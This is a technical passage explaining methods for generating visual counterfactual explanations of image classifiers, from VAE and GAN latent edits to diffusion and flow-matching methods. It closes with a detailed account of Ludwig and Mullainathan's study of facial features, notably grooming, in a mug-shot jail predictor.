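Rodríguez and colleagues object that many counterfactuals are trivial. For example, the owner of a smile classifier learns nothing new from a counterfactual that adds a smile. Their method, DiVE, looks for several different counterfactuals for each photograph in order to find features that the classifier should not be using.

DiVE starts with a VAE trained to give each number in the code a separate meaning as far as possible. It then searches for n changes to the code, ε₁ to εₙ, that minimise the sum of three penalties. The first increases when an altered image misses the requested score, and the second increases with the size of the change to the image or its code. The third is based on the squared cosine of the angle between each pair of changes, which is largest when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. This penalty stops the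 search from returning the same answer n times.

Different changes to the code can still all produce smiles. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore estimate how strongly each number in the code affects the classifier, using the average squared gradient of the classifier's log-probability. They assume that the most influential numbers represent the obvious feature, so they prevent the search from changing them. In another version, they group numbers that jointly affect the classifier and look for one counterfactual in each group.

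They compared the methods on a classifier that labels celebrity portraits as young or not. An explanation counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction while an independent network still predicted the correct label. Progressive exaggeration produced non-trivial explanations in 5% of cases, DiVE in 44%, and DiVE with grouping in 51%. But progressive exaggeration changed the fewest labelled facial attributes, 3.7 on average, compared with 4.6 for DiVE with grouping.

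This measure of success has a flaw. An adversarial example also fools the classifier without fooling an independent network, so it would count as a non-trivial explanation even though it reveals no bias that a person could recognise. Using a generator makes such images less likely, but human judges would be needed to show that the 51% are real discoveries. Rodríguez and colleagues did find that people's answers correlated significantly with those of the independent network.

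DiVE's images were more realistic than those of progressive exaggeration, with a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 29.4 against 35.8 for the smile classifier and 33.8 against 53.4 for the age classifier. Much of this realism came from replacing the VAE's pixel error, which gave distances of 55.9 and 47.7, with a comparison of features from a vision network. The feature comparison probably helps because it penalises a blurred hairline more than a slightly misplaced one.

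DiVE's distinction between trivial and non-trivial features depends on knowing what the classifier is supposed to detect. The distinction can't be drawn for a predictor of jailing, because nobody knows which features are the obvious ones. Looking for several different counterfactuals is still useful, because any single one may leave out features that the predictor uses.

Most later methods use other kinds of generator. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* uses a general-purpose diffusion model instead of components made for each data set, and reports more realistic images than previous methods and competitive results on other measures. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use flow matching, a newer way to train generators.

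### Straight lines in latent space

All these methods adapt the change to the individual photograph. A simpler method adds the same vector to every face's code, which moves each code along a straight line. Straight lines work badly in pixel space but often work well in latent space, because generators are trained to turn random codes into faces. These codes usually come from a normal distribution, which forms a solid cloud. A code between two faces' codes is normally still inside the cloud, so it also decodes to a face. The set of usable codes is therefore roughly convex, unlike the set of face images in pixel space.

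*GANSpace* (2020) applies principal component analysis to the intermediate codes w of StyleGAN2. The method feeds many random codes into the network, collects the resulting w codes, and finds the directions along which they vary most. This is the eigenface calculation with codes in place of pixels, but the results are much easier to interpret. For faces, the first few components control large changes such as apparent gender expression and head rotation. No single eigenface can depict head rotation, because turning a head moves almost every edge in the picture.

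BigGAN, another generator, has no intermediate code. Its random codes have no useful principal components either, since a standard normal distribution varies equally in all directions. As *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains, GANSpace instead analyses the features in one of the generator's early layers and uses linear regression to find which changes to the code produce them.

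Like eigenfaces, these components are computed without the predictor's score and must be perpendicular. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace's edits can mix several features heavily. They got better edits with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates and does not require perpendicular directions.

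To find the direction that matters for a judgement, one can regress the judgement on the codes, as one would on eigenface coordinates. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, did this for 34 attributes, including age, weight, trustworthiness and dominance. They generated 1,004 realistic faces with StyleGAN2 and had at least 30 people rate each face on each attribute, for more than a million ratings in total. They then fitted the average ratings to the 512 numbers in each face's code:

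y = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂.

The model explained between about 50% and 80% of the variation in average ratings for most attributes, when tested on faces left out of the fitting. It could not have explained all of it, because people disagree about faces. After reducing the codes to principal components, Peterson and colleagues found that as few as ten components might account for most of what the model could predict. So a short linear summary of a face's code, unlike one of its pixels, can contain a good deal of information about how people judge the face.

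Adding a multiple of the weights to a face's code then raises or lowers the attribute. Peterson and colleagues tested this in 20 preregistered experiments with 1,000 new participants, covering ten attributes on both generated faces and photographs of real people. Ratings rose steadily with the intended change in all but one experiment, on familiarity in real faces, which they had included as an example of a poor model. Oosterhof and Todorov's shape model did something similar in 2008, but this generator also renders hair, skin and lighting.

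StyleGAN2 makes it possible to test directly how much the coordinates matter. Each generated face has a random code and an intermediate code, both 512 numbers long, and either one determines the image. Peterson and colleagues applied the same linear method to the same faces and ratings with each kind of code, and the intermediate codes gave better results in every analysis. Dombrowski and colleagues compare the choice of coordinates to astronomy, where the planets' motions are much simpler to describe from the sun than from the earth. Ludwig and Mullainathan's objection to eigenfaces is therefore an objection to pixel coordinates, and it does not rule out a linear model in better coordinates. One could regress the jail predictor's score on a generator's codes in the same way.

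A straight line can still change more than its name suggests. Raising a face's apparent smartness sometimes added glasses. Ratings of trustworthiness and dominance had a correlation of −0.81, so a face altered to look more trustworthy will probably also look less dominant. *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* warns that a linear model fitted to one judgement may have learned a correlated one. If s is the direction for smartness and t the direction for trustworthiness, Peterson and colleagues can separate them by moving along

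s − t(s·t)/‖t‖²,

which is at right angles to t. This keeps the model's prediction of trustworthiness constant, though people's ratings may still change.

Averaged ratings also hide differences between people. In the supporting information for *Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2025) describe how to find a direction for one person. The participant sorts several hundred generated faces into, for example, trustworthy, untrustworthy and neither. The method then averages the faces in each group, as in a composite portrait, but uses their codes instead of their pixels. Subtracting the untrustworthy average from the trustworthy one gives the direction. Adding multiples of it to the "neither" average shows what that person takes trustworthiness to look like.

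Some of the variation between participants is noise. In one study, people who sorted faces less consistently had masculinity directions that were less like everyone else's. There was no such relation for trustworthiness, which suggested that people really differed about who looks trustworthy. In the next study, however, the relation held for both judgements. Agreement also depended on context, as people agreed more closely about who looks trustworthy enough to watch a child than about who could be trusted to fix a car.

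The choice of training photographs affects these lines too. The standard StyleGAN2 face model produces mostly smiling people because it was trained on portraits posted online. For two studies, Albohn and colleagues worked around this by finding codes for 2,484 neutral photographs and mixing them. They then retrained the generator on 47,724 neutral faces. They could move about six steps in either direction with the mixed codes before the images degraded, but only two to four with the retrained generator. They attribute the shorter range to the wider spread of the new codes, which makes each step a larger change to the face.

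## Counterfactuals from diffusion and flow-matching models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. It can start from a real photograph, whereas a GAN first requires a search for a latent code that reproduces the photograph. Adding noise to the photograph removes some of its details, and the model fills in new ones while the predictor's gradient steers it towards a different score.

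### Adding noise and removing it

To train the model, researchers mix random noise into real images in many small steps, often 1,000. After t steps the picture is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where x is the clean image and ε holds one random draw per pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 after the first step to almost 0 after the last, when only static remains. When ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, a pixel with a value of 0.8 and a draw of 0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94.

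A network receives z_t and t and learns to predict the noise. Rearranging the formula turns its prediction, ε_θ, into an estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t.

If the network predicts 0.4 for the example pixel, the estimate is 0.875. When there is a lot of noise, this one-step estimate is blurry, like a VAE's images, because it averages over the many clean images that could have produced the noisy one. To get a sharp image, the model removes only a little of the noise, makes a new prediction from the cleaner image, and repeats until no noise is left.

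### Steering with the predictor

Guidance changes the predicted noise at every step. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, derive the standard formula from Bayes' rule:

ε̂ = ε_θ − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y | z_t).

Here p(y | z_t) is the probability that a classifier assigns to the target class y, and the gradient is with respect to the noisy picture. The model now counts whatever lowers this probability as part of the noise and removes it. Multiplying the gradient by a number above 1 strengthens the guidance.

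The usual method adds noise to the photograph up to a chosen step τ, then denoises it with guidance until the picture is clean. The choice of τ limits what can change. Suppose one number records whether a man is clean-shaven (−1) or bearded (1), both are equally common, and a predictor gives bearded men a 0.9 probability of jail and clean-shaven men 0.1. We start from a clean-shaven man and guide the denoising toward the prediction "jail".

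With little noise (ᾱ = 0.9) and a random draw of zero, the noisy value is −0.95, and the odds that the man is clean-shaven are about 66 million to 1. Guidance divides these odds by 9, but he still almost certainly stays clean-shaven. With much more noise (ᾱ = 0.2), the noisy value is −0.45 and the odds are only 1.6 to 1. Guidance turns them into 5.5 to 1 in favour of a beard. But the added noise also affects features unrelated to the score. If glasses were equally common and recorded in the same way, a man without them would have a 38% chance of gaining them.

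Large features survive more noise than small ones. If the beard changed 100 such numbers together, the odds against a beard at ᾱ = 0.2 would still be about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. A value of τ that lets the model redraw a mole may therefore be far too low to let it add a beard, unless the guidance is very strong.

Experiments with real portraits show a similar pattern. FiRe and CLEAR, two methods from 2026, were both tuned on a smile classifier for CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, and both mix image and noise in simple proportions. FiRe reversed the classifier's decision in 87.3% of cases with 20% noise and in 99.9% with either 40% or 60%, but going from 40% to 60% raised the Fréchet inception distance from 1.98 to 8.14 (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, *FiRe*, 2026). CLEAR reversed the decision in 86.4%, 99.6% and 99.9% of cases at 20%, 40% and 60% noise (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, *CLEAR*,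 2026).

In both cases, the images made with 20% noise were also less realistic than those made with 40%, which we wouldn't expect from a simple trade-off. Perhaps the guidance kept altering details that the generator couldn't redraw properly with so little noise.

### Finding a usable gradient

The guidance formula requires the classifier's gradient at a noisy picture, but most classifiers are trained only on clean photographs, so their gradients on noisy pictures are unreliable. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in 2022, avoids this problem by denoising the picture completely at every step. It calculates the gradient on the clean result and applies it to the noisy picture. Besides the classification error, the loss includes two penalties for moving away from the original photograph, one based on pixels and the other on the features of a vision network.

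This is slow because, with τ = 60, the first step takes 60 rounds of denoising, the next 59, and so on, for a total of 1,830 rounds per counterfactual. If the attempt fails, DiME starts again with more weight on the classification error.

FastDiME (2024) replaces the inner loop with the one-step estimate x̂, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to τ instead of its square, but the gradient is calculated from a blurrier image. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by putting the one-step estimate into DiME with no other changes. The flip rate for a smile classifier fell from 97.2% to 55.2%, and the Fréchet inception distance rose from 3.17 to 95.76. Making the guidance eight times as strong raised the flip rate to 100%, but the distance was still 15.94.

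ACE (2023) begins with an adversarial attack on the classifier, in which the diffusion model denoises the altered picture before the classifier scores it. Denoising removes changes that look like static, so the attack has to find changes that survive, such as a different mouth. The denoiser has much the same function as the factor JJᵀ in a latent search. ACE then restores the original photograph wherever the picture has changed little. It needs about ten times as much memory as MaskDiME.

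DVCE (2022) uses a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. When this classifier's gradient differs too much from that of the classifier under study, DVCE adjusts it to lie within a fixed angle of the studied classifier's gradient. This uses the readable gradients of resistant classifiers while staying fairly close to the original model, but it requires training a resistant classifier first.

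### Keeping the change local

Guidance over the whole picture can alter the hair or background along with the mouth. At each step, MaskDiME therefore finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest and allows guided changes only there. It uses the top 5% of pixels for smiles and 10% for age, plus a small margin. Everywhere else, it restores the original photograph with the appropriate amount of noise. A smaller mask controls which of the new pixels enter the clean image given to the classifier. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, adding the masks to the stronger guidance cut the Fréchet inception distance from 15.94 to 0.71. A fixed mask gave 4.21.

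Masks also make the result depend less on chance. Because the noise is random, two runs on the same photograph give different counterfactuals. Guo and colleagues made five for each photograph and found that the average difference in appearance was 0.21 for DiME and 0.04 for MaskDiME. They attribute much of DiME's variation to irrelevant parts of the picture, so anyone looking at a single DiME counterfactual risks mistaking a random change for something the classifier uses.

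FiRe addresses another weakness of the recipe: the model can change almost anything early in denoising, including things it should leave alone, but very little late in the process. FiRe instead stays at 40% noise and adjusts the same noisy picture up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a network trained for the purpose predicts a sharp, clean image in one step. Regions that FiRe has begun to edit remain open to editing, so it can finish a partly formed smile.

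FiRe stops changing an image once the classifier gives the target class a probability of 85%. When Zeng and colleagues removed this rule, the extra changes left the flip rate at 99.9% but raised the Fréchet inception distance from 1.98 to 3.47. FiRe needs a newly trained generator for each set of images, while MaskDiME reuses existing ones. Training the generator for CelebA took about 20 hours on four processors.

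Both methods require choosing the size of the mask. That is easy for a smile, which is mostly in the mouth, but nobody knows how much of a mug shot a jail predictor uses. A mask covering 5% of the picture would rule out changes in skin tone or face width.

### Results on the same portraits

CelebA is the most common test dataset. The table gives results for one smile classifier on CelebA portraits at 128 by 128 pixels. sFID is a version of the Fréchet inception distance (FID) that compares counterfactuals made from half the photographs with the original photographs in the other half, which reduces the advantage of leaving most pixels unchanged. Face similarity compares the features that a face-recognition network extracts from the original photograph and its counterfactual, with a maximum of 1.

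| Method | FID (lower is better) | sFID (lower is better) | Face similarity | Labelled attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.73 | 3.72 | 97.2% |
| ACE (ℓ1 version) | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.87 | 2.94 | 97.6% |
| FastDiME | 4.18 | 6.13 | 0.76 | 3.12 | 99.0% |
| RCSB | 2.98 | 4.79 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 99.8% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 3.29 | 0.91 | 2.78 | 100.0% |
| FiRe | 0.69 | 3.14 | 0.93 | 1.71 | 100.0% |

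RCSB (2025) restricts changes to a fixed region. DiVE's Fréchet inception distance on this task was 29.4, so diffusion has greatly improved realism. The difference between MaskDiME and FiRe on that measure is too small to mean much. FiRe has a clearer advantage in changing about one fewer attribute per portrait. It is also about three times as fast, making 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes. Overlapping teams at the Technical University of Denmark developed MaskDiME and FiRe and ran the tests of their own methods.

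Results from other 2026 papers don't belong in this table, even for methods with the same names, because the tests differed. *CounterFlow* reports a success rate of only 16% for FastDiME, but it used a different classifier and tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, tested smile counterfactuals on CelebA itself, but they used another classifier and a stricter rule, which counted a flip only if the prediction of a second, smoother classifier also changed. Under that rule, FastDiME succeeded in 78% of cases, DiME in 90% and ACE in 96%.

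### Varied images and compressed codes

Portraits are an easy case because they all have the same layout. ImageNet is harder because its photographs show a thousand kinds of object in varied settings, and turning a brown horse into a zebra changes much more of the picture than adding a smile. On the horse-to-zebra task, DiME never changed the classifier's prediction, and FastDiME changed it 14% of the time.

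Latent diffusion adds and removes noise in an autoencoder's codes instead of in the pixels, which reduces the computation needed to use large generators trained on varied images. LDCE, the method introduced in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, ignores the classifier's gradient in patches where that gradient conflicts with what the generator associates with the target class. It changed the classifier's prediction for 88% of the horse and zebra images. But the autoencoder's reconstruction error slightly alters the whole picture. On the CelebA-HQ smile task, LDCE's Fréchet inception distance was 13.6, compared with 2.51 for MaskDiME.

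CLEAR reduces this error by copying the original pixels back outside a mask. Zeng and colleagues report a distance of 2.18 on the same portraits with the copying and 3.52 without it. CLEAR flipped 99.9% of the horses and zebras. RCSB flipped 94.7%, but its images were much more realistic, with a distance of 8.0 compared with CLEAR's 24.3.

### From denoising to flow matching

CLEAR's generator uses flow matching, which replaces noise prediction with the prediction of a velocity. In training, one draws a straight line from a random noise image x₀ to a real image x₁:

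x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

The velocity along this line is x₁ − x₀. A pixel that goes from 0.2 in the noise to 0.8 in the image has a constant velocity of 0.6. The network takes only x_t and t as input, and learns the average velocity of the lines that pass through x_t at time t. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction. CLEAR starts from a partly noisy code of the photograph and takes 20 steps.

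A velocity also makes it easy to see when the predictor and the generator push in opposite directions. Let v be the generator's velocity and u the push from the predictor. CLEAR splits u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it. If the part along v points backwards, CLEAR weakens it, removing more when the opposition is stronger. With v = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 4), CLEAR keeps about half of the backward part, so the push becomes (−0.51, 4).

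In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, keeping the whole push gave a flip rate of 99.7% but doubled the Fréchet inception distance to 4.47. Removing all of the backward part lowered the flip rate to 95.6%. As a compromise, CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the backward part. This filter could make the explanation less faithful, because if a predictor really depends on a feature that is unlikely under the generator, CLEAR would weaken the evidence of it.

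### A direct path between classes

Flow matching can connect two sets of real images without using noise, but *LeapFactual* (2025) still passes through noise. It runs the flow backwards under the original class, which should remove what identifies the class and leave the rest, such as a person's handwriting style. It then runs the flow forwards under the target class, and repeats the procedure if necessary.

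*CounterFlow*, from October 2026, converts images directly from one class to another. Training requires pairs of images, such as a 4 and the 9 it should become, but no such pairs exist. The method takes a batch of images the classifier labels 4 and a batch it labels 9, and pairs each 4 with the 9 whose autoencoder code is closest. The network learns the velocity from each 4 to its paired 9, with an added penalty if the classifier doesn't assign the target class near the end of the path. Images along the straight line between a pair are pixel blends with ghosting, but only the end of the path serves as the counterfactual.

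After training, CounterFlow needs no gradients from the classifier. It follows the learned path in 40 steps and reached the requested class for 99.6% of handwritten digits and every CIFAR-10 photograph. There are no results yet for faces or larger images.

CounterFlow's counterfactuals probably change the image more than is needed to change the classifier's prediction. In most of the published examples, the prediction switches to the new class early in the path, and the remaining steps make the picture more typical of that class. The velocity also reflects every difference between the paired images. If men with high scores from a jail predictor tended to wear darker shirts, the flow would learn to darken shirts even if shirt color didn't affect the score. A method that follows the predictor's gradient is less likely to make such a change.

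### Reusing large generators

Most of these methods need a generator trained on images like the ones under study. Training one takes time, and the generator may learn the same biases as the predictor. SCE-LITE-HQ instead uses Stable Diffusion 3, a large public text-to-image model, without retraining it, and can work on portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. In one example, Zeid and Bender found that a blond-hair classifier's counterfactual also changed eye colour, since blue eyes often go with blond hair in the data. FastDiME's lower-resolution counterfactual did not show this change.

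SCE-LITE-HQ takes its guidance from a copy of the original classifier, which it first trains to make similar predictions with smoother gradients, partly by training it to resist adversarial examples. For the blond-hair classifier, the original gradients led to a flip that a smooth second classifier confirmed in 28% of cases, compared with 72% for the copy's gradients. Zeid and Bender trained the second classifier in a similar way to the copy, so this comparison favours their method. The copy might also rely on slightly different features from the original.

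SCE-LITE-HQ searches for another explanation after blocking the regions it changed the first time. This works well for features in different places, such as hair and eyes, but not for features that overlap.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid gradient searches altogether. They use CLIP, a large pretrained network, to turn a photograph into a list of numbers z, and train a diffusion model to turn such lists back into images. They then fit a linear score wᵀz that imitates the predictor. To reverse the score by moving along a chosen direction v, they add

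δ = −2(wᵀz / wᵀv) · v.

The new score is wᵀz − 2wᵀz = −wᵀz, whatever the direction. For example, with w = (2, 0.1) and z = (1, 1), the score is 2.1. Reversing its sign takes a change of −2.1 along the first axis but −42 along the second, because the score barely depends on the second axis. The diffusion model was probably never trained on anything like the second result, and Bender and Morik report that some of their edits leave the range the model can handle.

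The directions can come from labels or from a calculation closely related to principal component analysis. Bender and Morik tested the calculation on pictures of a small square that varied in its brightness, its horizontal and vertical position, and the brightness of the background. It separated the two kinds of brightness but mixed horizontal position with vertical position. They point out that there is no unique way to separate the two positions. Eigenfaces have the same ambiguity, and using better coordinates did not remove it.

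The method produced about 12 portraits a second, while FastDiME produced about one on the same processor. The method's edits are less reliable. For a classifier of blond hair trained on biased data, 42% of the edits produced a confirmed flip, compared with 92% for the much slower method that SCE-LITE-HQ is derived from. One likely reason is that a linear score in CLIP's coordinates cannot reproduce everything the classifier does.

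### Starting from a concept or a sentence

Another way to get a readable result is to begin with the feature's name. Oueslati and colleagues built a diffusion model that has to predict a list of labelled concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", in the middle of its denoising network. The user replaces the value of one concept and lets the model finish the picture. The model makes two noise predictions, one with the requested concepts c′ and one without any request, and exaggerates the difference between them:

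ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(z_t, c′) − w · ε_θ(z_t).

This technique, classifier-free guidance, needs no gradient from a predictor. A larger w gives the request more weight. When the request was for a smile, a separate classifier classified the resulting image as smiling in 97.9% of cases, and the pixel changes were about a third smaller than with a latent version of DVCE.

The model rarely succeeded in adding beards to women. The classifier accepted only 1.3% of its edited images as bearded, compared with 75% for the latent DVCE, whose beards often looked pasted on. Oueslati and colleagues explain that CelebA contains almost no bearded women and that their model preserves such correlations. This helps with realism, but it prevents the method from showing how a predictor would score a bearded woman, which may be what someone checking for bias wants to know.

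Text-to-image models let people vary almost anything they can describe, rather than just the attributes on a fixed list of labels. Nobody has to label thousands of photographs for "tired eyes" or "an untidy collar" if the generator can already depict them from the phrase. TiME (2024) also works with access to the predictor's outputs but not its gradients. But text gives loose control over a picture. On the age task for CelebA-HQ, a face-recognition network matched the altered portrait to the original person in only 79% of TiME's counterfactuals, compared with all of MaskDiME's. Zeng and colleagues left text-guided methods out of their list of direct competitors because these methods use information beyond the predictor.

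That information is also the main limitation for discovery, since writing a prompt or a concept label requires someone to be able to name the feature already. One can ask for a smile when studying a smile classifier, but asking for "a man whom a judge would jail" when studying the jail predictor would show what the generator associates with those words, which may have little to do with the predictor. TiME partly avoids this by tuning the numerical codes through which text enters the generator, so the instruction need not be an existing word. People would then have to work out what the code means by looking at the altered faces, as they do with gradient-based counterfactuals. Text is more useful once someone suspects that untidy hair matters and wants to change only the hair to see whether the score changes.

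## The mug-shot study of judges' jailing decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan generated faces by following the jail predictor's gradient and asked strangers to describe how the faces differed. They then checked the descriptions against real mug shots and judges' real decisions. They could not have used a text prompt to ask for whatever raised or lowered the predictor's score, because they had no name for it.

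### The arrests

In the United States, a judge decides within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Cases typically take two to four months to resolve. By law, the judge should base the decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

Ludwig and Mullainathan downloaded records of 81,166 arrests in Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, from January 2017 to January 2020. After dropping unusable cases, such as those without a photograph, they had just over 51,000. They used about 23,000 to train the predictor and a validation set of 9,604 to test it. They left another 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted the article. No defendant appeared in more than one set, so the predictor could not do well on new cases by memorizing faces.

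In the validation set, 23.3% of defendants were jailed. This figure includes defendants who failed to post bail within three days, even if the judge had offered them release, so the outcome depends partly on what people can afford. A magistrate also sees each defendant before the judge does, and the records do not separate the two decisions.

### A quarter to a half of the signal

One predictor, built from decision trees, used the current charge, prior convictions, age and sex from the written records. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mug shot. A weighted average of the two gave the best available prediction of the judge's decision.

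The usual measure of such predictions is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen jailed defendant has a higher score than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The combined predictor had an AUC of 0.780 and the face-only predictor 0.625, so the face alone gets this far from guessing to the best available prediction:

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%.

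Another measure, R², is the share of the variation in decisions that a prediction explains. It was 0.11 for the two predictors together and 0.03 for the face alone, so the face alone explained 27.3% as much variation as the two together. This is why Ludwig and Mullainathan say the face captures between a quarter and a half of the predictable signal. The two measures give different results because the AUC depends only on how the predictor ranks defendants, while R² also depends on how close the scores are to the outcomes.

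A photograph also shows a person's sex and approximate age, which the decision trees already had. Neither figure therefore measures the share that only the face can supply, and removing the photograph would probably weaken the predictions less than these figures suggest.

The face explains only about 3% of the total variation in decisions. That helps little in predicting any one case, but jailing rates can still differ widely between groups. The quarter of defendants with the highest face scores went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. By comparison, the gap was 10.2 points between men and women and 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences.

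Rearrest risk does not seem to fully explain why judges' jailing decisions track defendants' faces, according to a rough calculation by Ludwig and Mullainathan. A one-point rise in the rearrest risk predicted from the records goes with a 0.61-point rise in the jailing rate, while a one-point rise in the face score goes with a 0.70-point rise. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, each point of face score would have to go with 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, points of rearrest risk. Among released defendants, it went with only 0.61 points.

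Nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have committed new offences. For the average over all defendants to reach 1.14, the figure among the jailed would have to be 2.88, nearly five times the figure among the released. Ludwig and Mullainathan find this implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making mistakes. Their calculation assumes that judges respond as strongly to risk in the records as to risk they think they see in a face. It also relies on arrests, which may themselves depend on how the police react to faces.

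### Known features and people's guesses

To test whether the network was simply using facial traits that psychologists already knew about, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid online workers to rate the mug shots for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, trustworthiness and dominance. Oosterhof and Todorov had studied the last two. Other workers saw pairs of real mug shots, matched on sex, race and approximate age, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. They earned five cents for each correct guess and learned the right answer after every pair, but they were right only 51.4% of the time.

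Sex alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in the network's scores, which were about 12 points higher for men than for women. Adding age, race, skin tone, the psychological traits and the guesses raised this to only 22.3%.

Some of the remaining 78% of the variation in the network's scores must be noise unrelated to judges, so Dell and Rambachan overstate the network's success when they describe all of it as predictive signal that known features do not explain. Ludwig and Mullainathan recognised this and looked at the decisions themselves. The network explained 3.3% of the variation in those decisions, compared with 1.6% for the known features and 0.25% for people's guesses. After they controlled for the known features and the guesses, a one-point rise in the face score still went with a rise of 0.62 points in the jailing rate, only slightly less than the 0.70 without these controls.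 Much of what the network had found was therefore new and relevant to the decisions.

### A trial run on age

Ludwig and Mullainathan made the morphs by training a GAN on the mug shots and searching its codes. Each search began at a random code, so the starting face was synthetic. They therefore did not have to find a code for a real photograph, and the published examples did not show anyone who had been arrested.

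The researchers first tried the method on the age predictor whose saliency map had marked nearly the whole face. Changing the pixels along the gradient changed the predicted age, but the image no longer looked like a face. Changing the GAN's codes along the gradient instead produced a realistic image of an older man.

The researchers then showed people 50 pairs of such images, drawn at random from a set of 100, and told them only that the images in each pair differed in some hidden way. The participants guessed which image had more of the hidden feature and learned the answer each time. After ten practice pairs, they picked the older face 97.8% of the time. They named age or hair colour in 81.5% of their descriptions of the difference.

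This shows that the images and instructions work for a familiar feature and a strong predictor. The network classified defendants almost perfectly as older or younger than the median. The jail predictor was much weaker, and a weak predictor's gradient may contain more noise. A closer test would have been to scramble many of the recorded ages until the age predictor was equally weak, then see whether people still named age.

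### Morphing towards jail

Using the jail predictor instead of the age predictor, the search could alter one synthetic face to raise its predicted chance of jail from 13% to 41%. The real difference in jailing rates would probably be smaller. On real photographs, each additional point of predicted chance went with only 0.70 points in the jailing rate, so the 28-point gap would correspond to about 20 points if the same relation holds for synthetic faces.

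Ludwig and Mullainathan showed 54 people 50 pairs each and asked which defendant would go to jail, again paying them and giving them feedback. At first, the participants did little better than chance. Their accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points after 20 pairs and reached 67% after 30. People looking at real mug shots had been right 51.4% of the time.

That comparison favors the morphs. For the real pairs, the correct answer was the judge's actual decision. No judge had ever seen the synthetic faces, so for the morphed pairs the correct answer came from the predictor's scores. Someone who could read the predictor's score perfectly from a face would get every morphed pair right. By the definition of the AUC, the same person would be right on only 62.5% of random pairs of one jailed and one released defendant, and probably on fewer when the two were of the same sex, race and age.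 The improvement with practice is better evidence, because it suggests that the morphs contained a consistent difference that people could learn to see.

The participants then described what they had seen, often using words such as "shaved", "cleaner", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy". Nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the defendant was, and the better-groomed face had the lower predicted risk.

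### Guarding against ink blots

Researchers looking at pairs of morphed faces might see differences that come from their own imagination, as people do with ink blots. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the Rorschach test problem. If they had looked at the morphs themselves and suggested grooming, nobody could have told whether the idea came from the procedure or from them.

They therefore left the naming to people outside the project. Three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the comments into their own categories, and a comment counted towards a category only if at least two of them agreed. When one assistant linked a comment to a category, another did the same 60% of the time, compared with about 5% expected from random sorting.

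The result also did not depend much on a few memorable pairs. For each participant who named grooming, Ludwig and Mullainathan looked at others who had seen mostly different pairs. Of these others, 31% also named grooming, compared with 35% of all participants.

Most of the participants might have agreed only because they shared a stereotype that men on their way to jail look scruffy. As a stronger check, another 343 people rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. If the first group had imagined the difference, these ratings should have had no relation to the predictor's scores. But an increase of one standard deviation in grooming was associated with a predicted risk 1.74 points lower, and controlling for the known features and people's guesses hardly changed this.

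Grooming still explained only 2.5% of the variation in the predictor's scores. Part of the reason is that people disagree about it: two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of just 0.14. Each validation photograph had about 11 ratings, and averaging them removes much of the noise. For k ratings with correlation r, the standard formula for the reliability of the average is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

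which here gives about 0.64. This is the correlation we would expect between the averages of two separate groups of 11 raters. Dividing 2.5% by 0.64 suggests that a noise-free measure of grooming would explain about 4%, which is still a small share.

### Holding grooming constant

To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed new morphs that changed the predicted risk but not grooming. The projection that separated smartness from trustworthiness in StyleGAN2's codes could be used here to remove from the gradient of predicted risk the part that lies along the gradient of grooming. This requires knowing the gradient of grooming, but nobody has rated the grooming of the synthetic faces, and collecting new ratings at each of the hundreds of steps in a morph would be far too slow. The gradient would have to come from a network that predicts the ratings, and the one they trained was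 off by 0.63 points on average, when the standard deviation of the ratings was only about 1.

Suppose, for example, that grooming is the sum of beard tidiness and hair tidiness, but the grooming network detects only beard tidiness. Predicted risk falls by one point for each unit of beard tidiness, hair tidiness and face width, so its gradient is (−1, −1, −1). The grooming network's gradient is (1, 0, 0), and the projection leaves (0, −1, −1). Each step makes the face narrower, as intended, but also makes the hair untidier. Because untidy hair raises the predicted risk, these errors add up instead of cancelling out, and over hundreds of steps the defendant becomes scruffy again.

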